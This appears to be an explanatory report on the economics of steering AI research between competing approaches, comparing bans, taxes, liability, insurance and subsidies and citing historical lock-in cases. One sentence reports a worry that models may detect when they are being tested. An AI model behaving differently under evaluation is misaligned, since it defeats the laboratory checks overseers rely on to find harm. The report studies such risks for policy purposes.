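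The planner's choice changes sharply around this threshold. With the square-root function, the planner puts about 13% of scientists on A if µ is 0.2 and about 80% if µ is 0.4, while the market puts 88% there in both cases. Even if regulators later made sure that every sector used the right technology, the market's division of scientists would lose about 16% of the attainable value at µ = 0.2, but less than 0.5% at µ = 0.4. Whether the concentration is a serious mistake therefore depends on how likely the neglected approach is to be harmful, which is hard to estimate before anyone has used it.

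The planner rarely abandons either approach completely, because the first few scientists on an approach add a lot and because sectors differ. Suppose both approaches advanced in the first period, half the sectors used each, and only A proved harmful. If µ was 0.2 at the start, using B everywhere is worth 0.42 without further research. Advancing A alone would raise this to 0.51, because the sectors best suited to A get little from B. The planner favours B in this case but keeps some scientists on A.

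### What a fallback is worth

The same numbers give a value for having B ready in advance. If A proves harmful and no further research takes place, society gets nothing without B. With a version of B that has advanced one step but nobody has used, society gets 0.35 if µ is 0.2 and 0.20 if µ is 0.4. If half the sectors had already used B, society would get 0.375 and 0.25 respectively, on average, including the cases in which B also proved harmful. The gain from this earlier use is larger when µ is 0.4 because there is more harm to discover.

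Before anyone knows whether A is harmful, these amounts must be multiplied by the chance that society will need the fallback, so the insurance is worth 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 in the second. B is also useful if A turns out to be safe, because it suits some sectors better, which adds about 0.12 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. But at that stage another step on A would be worth 0.45 or 0.40, more than twice as much as B's first step in either case.

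The example therefore supports some research on a lagging approach, though not an equal split. It also shows that much of the benefit can come from serving different users, even when no disaster occurs. For instance, world models might work better in robots than language models do, which would justify funding them even if language models prove safe.

### Two versions of the paper

In the abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2024, Gans reported that markets tend to concentrate research inefficiently on leading approaches. He removed that statement from the revised abstract of January 2025 and highlighted the motive to double down on harmful technologies, presenting it as a challenge to common intuitions about diversification.

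The July draft already described further progress on the leading approach as a form of insurance. The revision keeps that argument, and its main changes are to replace the word "insurance" with "option value" and to give the argument more prominence. One result in the July draft concerns a case in which A is ahead, each approach has a 50% chance of being harmful and crowding causes no distortion. The planner then wants more scientists on A than the market provides if δ is below 1.5∆, but not otherwise.

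The July draft presented the over-concentration result as an addition to the distortions that other economists had found. The later version credits it to Hopenhayn and Squintani's crowding model, which may explain why the abstract no longer includes the result. Both versions keep both findings in their conclusions, but someone who read only one abstract could miss one of them. The findings are compatible. Crowding puts too many scientists on the leading approach even without any harm, while doubling down is a reason why a planner who knows about the harm might still want many of them there.

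### Learning by use and learning in the laboratory

The advice depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about harm only through use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes instead that evidence arrives with time, however many sectors use the technology, and that some sectors may be unable to go back once they have adopted it. Under these assumptions, society should adopt slowly at first and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely, because waiting brings information and early use risks permanent damage.

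Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares the two kinds of learning. For example, an AI system might bring a benefit of 1 per period when everyone uses it, with a 40% chance of also causing harm of 3 per period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But full use reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, so society can withdraw it if it is. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and brings a further 1 in the second period. The expected total over both periods is 0.4, so the trial is worthwhile despite the expected initial loss.

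If a laboratory could always detect the harm, society would do better. It would wait one period, avoid the harm entirely and gain 0.6 on average. In this example, waiting for a laboratory's results beats immediate use only if the laboratory detects a harmful system at least 75% of the time.

If people can't stop using a harmful system, immediate full use loses 0.4 and society should wait. When the chance of harm is slightly lower, at 35%, and there is no laboratory, the best choice is for just under half the economy to use the system in the first period. This limited trial is worth about 0.1, even though some of the damage may be permanent.

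Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of this work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before a system is on the market. Teachers and students change their behaviour in response to a chatbot, and researchers can't easily reproduce that in a laboratory. They can more easily test whether a model will help someone write malicious code. Learning by use doesn't help with harms that society could not recover from.

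Learning about harms in the laboratory also weakens the case for doubling down on the leading approach. In the earlier example, suppose a perfect test could reveal whether B was harmful before any sector used it. Society would then use B only if it was safe, so advancing B alone would be worth ½ × (1 − µ), or 0.40 if µ is 0.2 and 0.30 if µ is 0.4. Both are more than the 0.25 from advancing A. Better tests would therefore help the lagging approach, whose harms are still unknown, more than a leading approach whose harms people have already found.

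When Gans extends the model so that research can uncover harm, the chance of uncovering it in an approach rises with the share of scientists working on that approach. A neglected approach therefore stays uncertain partly because few scientists work on it. Bengio and colleagues worry about models that can detect when they are being tested, which would make learning about harm in the laboratory less reliable for the leading approach too.

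### How far the case for doubling down extends

The argument for doubling down holds only if the harm is moderate. With ∆ = 1, the planner doubles down when the probability that B is harmful exceeds 9% for δ = 1.1, 33% for δ = 1.5, and 47% for δ = 1.9. If δ is above 2, a second step no longer makes a harmful A worth using, so the planner has no reason to improve it. If δ is below 1, A is worth using even without further progress. Doubling down may therefore be a reasonable response to unreliable advice or moderate amounts of fraud, but not to a risk of human extinction, which no improvement in quality could plausibly outweigh.

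This result also requires harm to stay the same as quality rises. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows in proportion to quality, because people can do more damage by misusing a more capable system. Their model implies that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows faster too. If A causes harm of 1.5 at quality 1 and 3 at quality 2, a second step makes it worth −0.5 instead of 0.25. A smaller increase in harm can also change the answer. If harm rises only from 1.5 to 1.9, advancing A is worth 0.05, and the planner favours B for any µ up to one half.

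Some harms of AI probably shrink with progress. A better chatbot may give bad legal advice less often, for example. If the second step cuts A's harm from 1.5 to 1, advancing A is worth 0.5, and B's first step can't be worth more, even if B is certainly safe. The case for concentrating research on one approach is strongest for errors that better models make less often, and weakest for misuse and loss of control, where greater ability is part of the danger.

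The planner's choice also depends on the assumption that the two harms are independent. Suppose that discovering harm in A raises the probability that B is harmful from 20% to 40%. The planner would then favour A instead of B. The harms could be linked in this way if they came from something that any capable AI makes possible, such as automated cyberattacks, but this would be less likely if the harm in A came from a training method that B doesn't use. Advocates of non-agentic predictors attribute much of the danger to such a method, training systems to pursue goals.

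The model has only two approaches, whereas a government could support several. If three lagging approaches each had an independent 40% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one was safe would be about 94%. This would help only if society could find out which one was safe before relying on it. The scientists would also be spread across more projects, so each project would be less likely to succeed.

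Finally, Gans assumes that sectors can drop a harmful technology at once. If they couldn't, a harmful A that stayed at quality 1 would be worth −0.25. Advancing A would then gain 0.5, while advancing B would gain nothing until sectors could move to it. Lock-in makes continuing to advance A more attractive once the harm appears, but before then it is a reason to limit how many sectors come to depend on A.

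### Failures that every system shares

Harm in these models adds up across sectors, so a failure in every sector on one day does no more harm than the same failures spread over a year. In practice, simultaneous failures could do much more harm. Suppose each AI approach has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If every hospital in a city uses the same approach, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. If half of them use a second approach that fails independently, that chance falls to 0.01%. There is about a 2% chance that half of them fail, but patients can then go to the other half. The expected number of hospital failures is the same in both cases.

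Relying on one system can make decisions worse even without such a breakdown. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator.

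If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to take the next name on the same list. A separate evaluator would make more mistakes overall, but different ones, and might notice a good candidate whom the algorithm had ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, although the two would hire better people on average if both relied on their own evaluators. As with crowding, each firm ignores its effect on the other.

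Their examples suggest a modest loss. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and there is no loss under one standard model of ranking errors. With 15 candidates and a particular pattern of errors, the second firm does better by sharing the algorithm than by using an equally accurate evaluator of its own.

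Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, study a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They show that when firms choose for themselves, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best attainable. They call this reassuring, though a loss of up to half is still large. The guarantee requires that no candidate has negative value to a firm, and that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate the second condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. A systematic bias that many AI systems had learned from the same data could cause such violations.

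These results concern firms that share one algorithm. AI companies that concentrate on one approach still train their own language models, so the question is whether those models fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions that had since been settled. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar internal designs.

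Copies of a single model are an extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of such copies had an average correlation of 0.68. By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are as useful as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, so ten copies were only as useful as about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

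High correlations don't prove that the models are too similar, because some questions are hard for everyone in much the same way. For example, two people who each give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have perfectly correlated errors, since they miss in the same direction on every toss. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically with the assumptions about how much agreement to expect. The forecasting results do show that asking three companies' models is far from asking three unrelated experts. But they don't show how much of the overlap comes from the language-model approach itself, which would require a comparison with equally capable systems of another kind.

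Some of the overlap in failures might disappear without a new approach. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research which found that, for many tasks, there are equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A hospital group could therefore reduce its shared failures by buying language models trained on different data, at much lower cost than developing a rival technology. Only the failures that all language models share, however developers train them, are a reason to pursue a different approach.

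### Losing the people who know the alternatives

Gans also assumes that scientists can change approach freely between periods, on the grounds that each period is long enough for them to retrain. This assumption matters most when the planner wants to move scientists off A. With µ at 0.2 and the square-root function, the planner wants 87% of scientists on B once A proves harmful. If the market has put only 12% there, most of the others have to move.

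Suppose scientists who move to B are half as productive there as those who already worked on it. The planner then wants only a little over 40% of scientists on B, and the expected value of the second period falls from about 0.37 to 0.31. A shortage of trained people makes it sensible to stay with an approach that the planner would otherwise leave. Someone who saw only the final choice might think the leading approach is better than it is.

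If half of the scientists had worked on B from the start, the second period would be worth about 0.35, so their skills would recover most of the loss. But moving from 88% to 50% of scientists on A in an earlier period would have cut the chance of advancing A from 94% to 71%. Whether the even split is worthwhile depends on how likely A is to prove harmful and how hard it is to retrain people. AI researchers may be able to move fairly easily between language models and world models, which share many methods and tools. Someone who has spent ten years on chatbots would probably need longer to learn to write mathematical proofs of safety.

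Gans's work on learning about harms comes closer to the usual case for diversity. By the time harm emerges, the leading approach may have advanced so far that switching is difficult or impossible, and a regulator may have no workable alternative to promote. The paper therefore recommends supporting a variety of AI designs, including ones that developers neglect, even while a single design dominates in use.

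## Economic models comparing bans, taxes, liability and subsidies

If an approach proves harmful, a government can ban it, tax it, make people pay for the damage afterwards or subsidise an alternative. Gans compares the first three options in his model of two approaches and finds that putting a price on harm usually works better than a ban. Other economists reach different conclusions by changing his assumptions about how large the harm is, who can pay for it and whether society can stop using the technology.

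### How each policy reaches researchers

Researchers in the model earn what users will pay for an improvement, so a policy aimed at users also changes what researchers work on. Suppose, as before, that each step of progress is worth 1 and a harmful approach does damage of 1.5. Approach A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while approach B is undeveloped and has a 40% chance of being harmful.

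A ban on using A makes further progress on it worthless, so all the researchers move to B. A ban on researching A also sends them to B, but everyone can keep using the existing version of A for free. A harm-based tax charges users of A 1.5. They stop using the existing version, which is worth only 1, but an improved version worth 2 would still leave them a gain of 0.5 after the tax, so some researchers stay with A.

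Gans's version of ex post liability is strict, meaning that people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The lawyer Gabriel Weil also proposes strict liability for AI, which The Economist's *Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* compares to the rules for keeping wild animals. Liability covers B as well as A, so anyone considering B must allow for the possibility of paying damages.

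The tax doesn't cover B, because Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only an approach with proven harm. He thinks it would be hard, practically or politically, to tax a technology that nobody has used. If the regulator could tax B too, it would charge 1.5 for A and 0.6 (40% of 1.5) for B. Gans proves that taxes equal to expected harm lead to the planner's choices in use and research, as long as crowding causes no distortion of its own.

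In Gans's model, when the regulator can tax only A, liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

### A worked comparison

This example assumes that the chance of advancing an approach is 0.8 times the square root of its share of researchers, so even if everyone works on B, they fail one time in five. The table adds two benchmarks that Gans does not rank, the planner's choice and no policy.

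| Policy | Researchers on A | Chance that society adopts B and B is harmful | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's choice | 73% | 17% | 0.22 |
| Liability | 31% | 27% | 0.21 |
| Tax on A | 6% | 31% | 0.18 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 32% | 0.16 |
| No policy | 86% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Ban on researching A | 0% | 32% | −0.08 |

These values follow from the formulas in Gans's appendix, with two corrections. His summary of outcomes adds the expected liability payment on B instead of subtracting it, and his figure for what B's developers earn when only they succeed omits the payment.

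The research ban does worst because it leaves A in use and stops anyone from improving it. If B fails, every sector keeps using a technology that does more harm than good, and society loses 0.25. If B succeeds, half the sectors still prefer A, and society loses about 0.04. Doing nothing is much better, since most researchers then work on A and have a 74% chance of making its benefits outweigh its harm.

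Doing nothing is also about as good as banning the use of A. The ban prevents harm from A, but it also removes the chance of a better A and relies entirely on B. If B has also advanced one step and proved harmful, banning the use of both is worth nothing, whereas a tax or liability on both is worth about 0.24, because developers still have a reason to improve them.

The choice of policy matters less when B is less likely to be harmful. If the chance that B is harmful is 20% instead of 40%, liability and the tax are each worth about 0.30 and the use ban 0.28. A government that is fairly confident B is safe therefore loses little by choosing whichever of the three is easiest to enforce.

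A ban on use may also be hard to sustain. If someone improved A despite the ban, the government would want to lift the ban, because the improved version's benefits would outweigh its harm. Researchers who expected this would keep working on A. Gans sets this problem aside by assuming that governments stick to their announced policies.

### Regrettable substitution

The tax on A makes its users pay for the harm they cause, but it divides researchers between A and B less well than liability does. An advance on A alone is worth 0.25 to society and an advance on B alone 0.20. But under the tax, A's developers would earn 0.25 and B's 0.50, because nobody charges B's users for the harm they may be causing. About 94% of researchers therefore work on B, although the planner would put only 27% there.

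Most of the loss comes from this shift in research. If the tax stayed in place but researchers split between the approaches as the planner wanted, the expected value would rise from 0.18 to just under 0.22. Gans shows that a lower tax on A can help, because it offsets the missing tax on B. If both approaches advance, the best tax on A is 0.75, half the harm A does. If B had a 50% chance of being harmful, the best tax on A would be zero.

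Regrettable substitution means replacing a product known to be harmful with a less-tested one that proves as bad or worse. Jacob, Depret and Oros (2025), in *Innovating safely*, study how public policies can prevent it. In a partial example from Gans's introduction, governments phased out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

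Something similar could happen in AI if a government taxed language models for proven harms but taxed no other approach. Investors would then have reason to prefer any approach whose harms had not yet been documented, whether or not it was safer. The risk is smaller for an approach designed to avoid a known danger, such as a predictor that pursues no goals, but a good design can't substitute for a record of safe use.

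### When nobody can pay for the harm

Liability doesn't quite match the planner's result in the worked case because Gans assumes limited liability, meaning that people never pay more than they gain from using a technology. B's first version is worth 1, so if it causes harm of 1.5, its users pay only 1. They expect to pay 0.4 instead of 0.6, which makes B look slightly better than it is. Without the cap, liability would reproduce the planner's choices exactly.

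The cap matters far more when the harm is larger. Suppose a harmful approach does damage of 3. Nobody should use A any more, because even an improved version is worth only 2. Nobody should use B's first version either, because it is worth 1 and its expected harm is 1.2 (40% of 3). But the cap limits what its users would pay to 1, so they expect to pay only 0.4 and use it anyway.

Liability, a tax on A and a ban on using A then all lead every researcher to work on B. Researchers succeed 80% of the time, and society loses 0.1 on average from each success, so the expected loss is 0.08. Banning the use of both A and B would avoid this loss, as would liability without a cap.

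Gans proves his ranking only for harms of up to twice the value of one step, and says that larger harms strengthen the case for prohibition. This example suggests that prohibiting only the approach with proven harm may not be enough. If the possible harm is very large, an untested rival may need restrictions before there is any evidence against it. Those restrictions would also make it harder for a safer approach to compete.

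Gans's cap is fairly generous because he counts the gains of both users and developers as money available to pay for harm. If courts held only one of them responsible, less money would be available and liability would deter less.

### Compulsory insurance

Limited liability can leave a company with too little incentive to invest in safety. If a company with $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the company expects to lose only $100 million because it can't pay more than it has. A safety measure that costs $200 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million but the company's expected loss by only $50 million, so the company doesn't adopt it. A government can try to get around this problem by requiring developers to buy insurance.

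If the company must insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium is $1 billion a year. The safety measure would cut this to $500 million, so the company would now adopt it. In Gans's example with harm of 3, a compulsory premium equal to the expected harm would be 1.2 for B. This is more than B is worth, so nobody would use B.

Insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can tell whether the company has become safer. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can audit their customers, make them bear part of each loss and refuse to cover those who don't meet safety standards.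 But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to treat safety as a formality.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, because customers and ordinary liability already give companies some reason to prevent everyday accidents. Ideally, a specialised insurer owned by the AI developers it insures would provide the cover, giving each developer a financial interest in the others' safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay with the same company.

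Insurers may be unwilling to cover liability for AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from the liabilities they cover for companies. An insurer's assets are also limited, so a large enough disaster would bankrupt both it and the developer, and insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

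Liability insurance could also favour the leading approach. An insurer can use years of claims to set a premium for chatbots, but it would have to guess the premium for a new kind of system and might charge extra for the uncertainty. That extra charge would discourage regrettable substitution, which means replacing a harmful technology with one that is as bad or worse, but it would also penalise safe new systems.

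### When developers and regulators disagree

Even a developer that can pay for any harm may release a risky AI system if it doesn't expect to have to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can release a system to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. If developers and society agree about the risks, unlimited liability leads to the best outcome. If developers are more optimistic than society, they expect to pay less in damages and release systems that the regulator would hold back.

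For example, suppose users will pay 10 each for a system. The regulator expects it to cause harm of 12 per user to other people, but the developer expects only 6. Under unlimited liability, the developer expects to earn 4 per user and releases the system, while the regulator expects society to lose 2 per user.

A tax of 12 per user, paid in advance, would stop the general release, but an optimistic developer would still test on too many people. It thinks good test results are more likely than the regulator does, so it sees more value in testing. In one version of the model, the chance of learning something from a trial rises with the square root of the number of users, so a developer that thinks a trial is twice as valuable, relative to its cost, tests on four times as many people.

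The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. But the corrected tax is lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend setting the size of the trial directly, then approving or withdrawing the system based on the results. The regulator then doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because all developers in the model are at least as optimistic as the regulator and want to test on at least as many people as the limit allows.

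This conclusion depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a policy that overrides the developer's optimism is bound to look good. If the developer is right that the harm is only 6, the same policy delays or blocks a useful system. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. They prefer testing and approval when disagreement is large, companies can't pay, or nobody can trace harm to a particular system. For instance, it would be very hard to trace political polarisation to one chatbot.

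The paper's advice has changed since its first version. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reported that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was sufficient. They favoured combining testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even with limited liability. In the 2026 model, testing followed by approval achieves the best outcome without liability.

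That model has only one developer, no choice between approaches and no fixed costs for running a trial. In practice, a small company with a new approach would find those costs harder to cover than a large chatbot developer would, so a testing requirement could increase market concentration even if it made each system safer.

### Who looks for the harm

These policies also need someone to find out whether a technology is harmful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend part of its budget investigating possible harm before launch, which leaves less for developing the product and makes success less likely. In the model, a regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale.

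In one model, fines and bans designed to make the regulator act efficiently give the firm no reason to investigate how harmful its product is. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that discovers harm gains nothing and may have to pay a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans them. The firm could avoid the ban by showing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all its profit.

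A government that wants firms to investigate the harms of their products would have to accept some inefficiency elsewhere, such as lower fines for firms whose products prove very harmful. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should do most of the investigating where they can assess harm cheaply and research by firms would seriously slow innovation, and that firms should do more where the opposite is true. Investigating AI may be expensive for both firms and regulators, because developers compete for the same few specialists and regulators have less access to the systems.

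Competition makes each firm in the model investigate less, because a firm that diverts resources to investigation is more likely to lose the market. Total investigation can still rise because more firms are investigating. When the choice is between approaches, however, ten language-model developers might all investigate the same harms while nobody examines a rival approach.

### When society can't go back

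Gans assumes that users can stop using a harmful technology immediately. If they can't, neither a tax nor a liability payment undoes the damage, and it may be better to slow adoption from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman reach that conclusion for a new technology that could replace an old, safe one, when some sectors couldn't stop using the new one after a disaster.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster now, multiplied by the probability that the sector is then stuck with the technology and by the cost of being stuck. The probability of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one.

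Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Output with the old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology, which starts level with the old one.

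| Years without a disaster | Sectors that should use a technology growing 2.6% a year | Sectors that should use one growing 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one. The faster technology is more attractive at first because it soon outperforms the old one, but later its greater potential for damage matters more. The exact dates shouldn't guide policy, because nobody has measured the chance of disaster or the share of sectors that would be stuck.

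Several assumptions separate this model from Gans's.

| Assumption | Gans | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative to the technology in question | A rival that may also be harmful | An old technology known to be safe |
| Stopping after harm appears | Always possible | Impossible for some sectors |
| Learning about harm | Only through use | With time, whether or not anyone uses it |
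| Size of the harm | Fixed, and smaller than the value of two steps of progress | Grows with quality, and in the main case exceeds the technology's output |
| Progress | Depends on where researchers work | Continues at a fixed rate |

Irreversibility justifies delay. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. If the damage is small relative to output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead of slowing it down.

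The two papers agree more on policy instruments. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes can achieve the best outcome if each sector pays for the expected harm that its firms would otherwise ignore. For example, in a sector where a disaster would cause damage worth three times output and firms would bear a third of it, the tax on the slower technology would start at about 71% of output and fall to 19% after 30 years without a disaster.

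A single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough, because it can delay adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first. For example, social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and adopt it early despite the damage to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely while barring the technology from high-risk ones until it has a longer safety record. This ban on use is temporary and applies only to some sectors, whereas Gans's ban covers the whole economy.

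They don't test Gans's claim that liability beats a tax. They leave liability out because it works essentially like a tax in their model, and because a threat to charge firms after a disaster may not be credible when those firms have already stopped using the technology wherever they can. Their case for slow adoption is also little help in deciding which approach researchers should work on, since the direction of research is fixed in their model.

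### Giving defenders a head start

A government can also control who receives a technology first. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group through Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an example of a developer testing for risks before a wider release. Early access can also give people time to protect themselves.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. If the bank gets the AI model before the attacker does, it can repair some flaws before an attack begins. Liability for the harm gives the bank a stronger reason to find and repair flaws during that time.

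Full liability isn't always best, even if the bank gets a head start. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its software quickly, the attacker hurries too, and the bank's extra spending may exceed the harm it prevents. With a longer head start, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker has no access to the model. But a longer head start also delays everyone else's use of the model, and if that use is valuable enough, a shorter head start with partial liability can be better.

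In Gans's earlier model, more complete liability improved outcomes because it brought users closer to paying for the harm they caused. In the later model, the attacker responds to the defender's precautions, so stronger liability can lead to wasted effort. Staged access may reduce the harm from a powerful language model without moving any research to another approach. It could also strengthen the leading approach by making its most dangerous versions acceptable to release.

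### Subsidies and lasting changes of direction

Subsidies act on research directly. In the earlier crowding example with the exponential function, a bonus of about 54% on the prize for the lagging approach would lead researchers to divide as the planner wanted. With the square-root function, any bonus would make the division worse, so a government would need to know how quickly returns diminish to set the right bonus.

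A subsidy can also reduce expected value if users pay nothing for harm. In Gans's worked example, if a government subsidises B until researchers divide equally between A and B, but does nothing about the harm from A, expected value falls from 0.16 to 0.11. This is because many sectors continue to use A, and moving researchers to B makes A less likely to improve enough to outweigh its harm.

A temporary subsidy may have a lasting effect on research. The best-known model of this is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, by Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012), which considers clean and dirty technologies. If the two are close substitutes, the more advanced one wins most of the market, which attracts more research and increases its lead. If the dirty technology is ahead, a government can subsidize clean research until the clean technology overtakes it. The subsidy can then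 end, because researchers will keep working on the clean technology for profit.

Suppose the dirty technology is twice as good as the clean one, and whichever technology researchers work on improves by 10% a year. If a subsidy moves them all to the clean technology now, it overtakes the dirty one after eight years. If the government waits five years, the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime, and catching up takes thirteen years from the switch. Delay therefore makes the subsidy last longer and cost more.

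Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend a tax as well as the subsidy, to reduce pollution while the clean technology catches up. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be higher and would reduce output more. If the technologies are poor substitutes, a temporary policy isn't enough, because users still need the dirty one and research on it remains profitable.

The result would apply to AI only if a safer approach could do most of what language models do. World models might take over some work in robotics, but they are less likely to replace chatbots for writing and legal advice. A system with formal safety guarantees might win customers only in a few fields where failure is very expensive. Support for such approaches could still be worthwhile, but it might have to be permanent.

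A subsidy also works only if the safer approach can catch up. Chatbot developers receive so much private money that a modest public programme might not stop their rivals from falling further behind. The subsidy could also help the leading approach if advances in a rival improve language models. For instance, a chatbot developer could add a publicly funded world model to its existing agents and keep its lead.

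The government must also know which approach is safer. In energy, it can measure the carbon in each fuel and tax it directly. AI has no comparable measure of harm, and the harms of the approach the government might subsidise are uncertain too. A permanent switch is valuable if the new approach is safer, but if it isn't, the forces that keep researchers working on it will make the mistake hard to reverse.

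## Historical cases of technologies that became hard to replace

Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes a technology costly to leave even when a rival would be better. Crowding wastes some research effort, but lock-in could also make the mistake unreasonably expensive for a government to correct once it has noticed the problem. Several industries seem to have become locked in, though economists disagree about how many had chosen badly. Others gave up a harmful technology once governments insisted.

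### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known explanation of why technologies become hard to replace. In its model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every adoption makes a technology more valuable to later users, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Each user picks whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

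Suppose the two technologies start with these values, and each adoption adds 1 to the value of the technology adopted.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who prefer A | 10 | 8 |
| Users who prefer B | 5 | 10 |

At first, people follow their own preferences. Once B is three users ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B, so everyone chooses B from then on. A needs a lead of six to win over the people who prefer B. Until one of them has the lead it needs, each new user is equally likely to choose A or B. Reaching one of these leads takes 18 users on average, and the chance that A wins is 3/(3 + 6), or one third, even though A is worth 1.5 less than B to the average person when both have the same number of users.

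If a government buys three units of A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning doubles to two thirds. Intervening later costs more. When A is 20 users ahead, someone who prefers B needs a subsidy of 15 to choose it, and the amount rises by 1 with each further user of A. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the work, points out that a small subsidy at this stage changes nobody's choice, while a large one can drive out the leader. A government that wants both technologies to survive therefore has only a narrow range of subsidies to choose from.

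Technologies don't become hard to replace in this way when adoption makes them less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, so some users turn to other sources and the market settles into a predictable split. Railways are closer to the opposite case, where adoption makes a technology more attractive. The reference article *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same gauge.

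Arthur keeps the model simple by assuming that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and that users don't care what later users will choose. The first assumption matters a great deal in the dispute over typewriter keyboards.

### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Early competing designs used heavy water (made with a heavier form of hydrogen), gas and graphite, or liquid sodium. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate the world market although experts considered it inferior, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines.

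The Navy wanted a compact reactor and successfully tested a prototype for its submarine Nautilus in 1953. The design moved from submarines to power stations partly because of a budget decision. According to Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the Eisenhower administration decided that a similar reactor for an aircraft carrier would be too expensive. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American reactor research, removed the naval features and turned the project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. It was by far the largest of the five projects in the commission's first civilian programme. Some people doubted that it was wise to convert a naval project into a full-scale plant that could not produce power at an economic price, but this was the quickest and surest way to build one.

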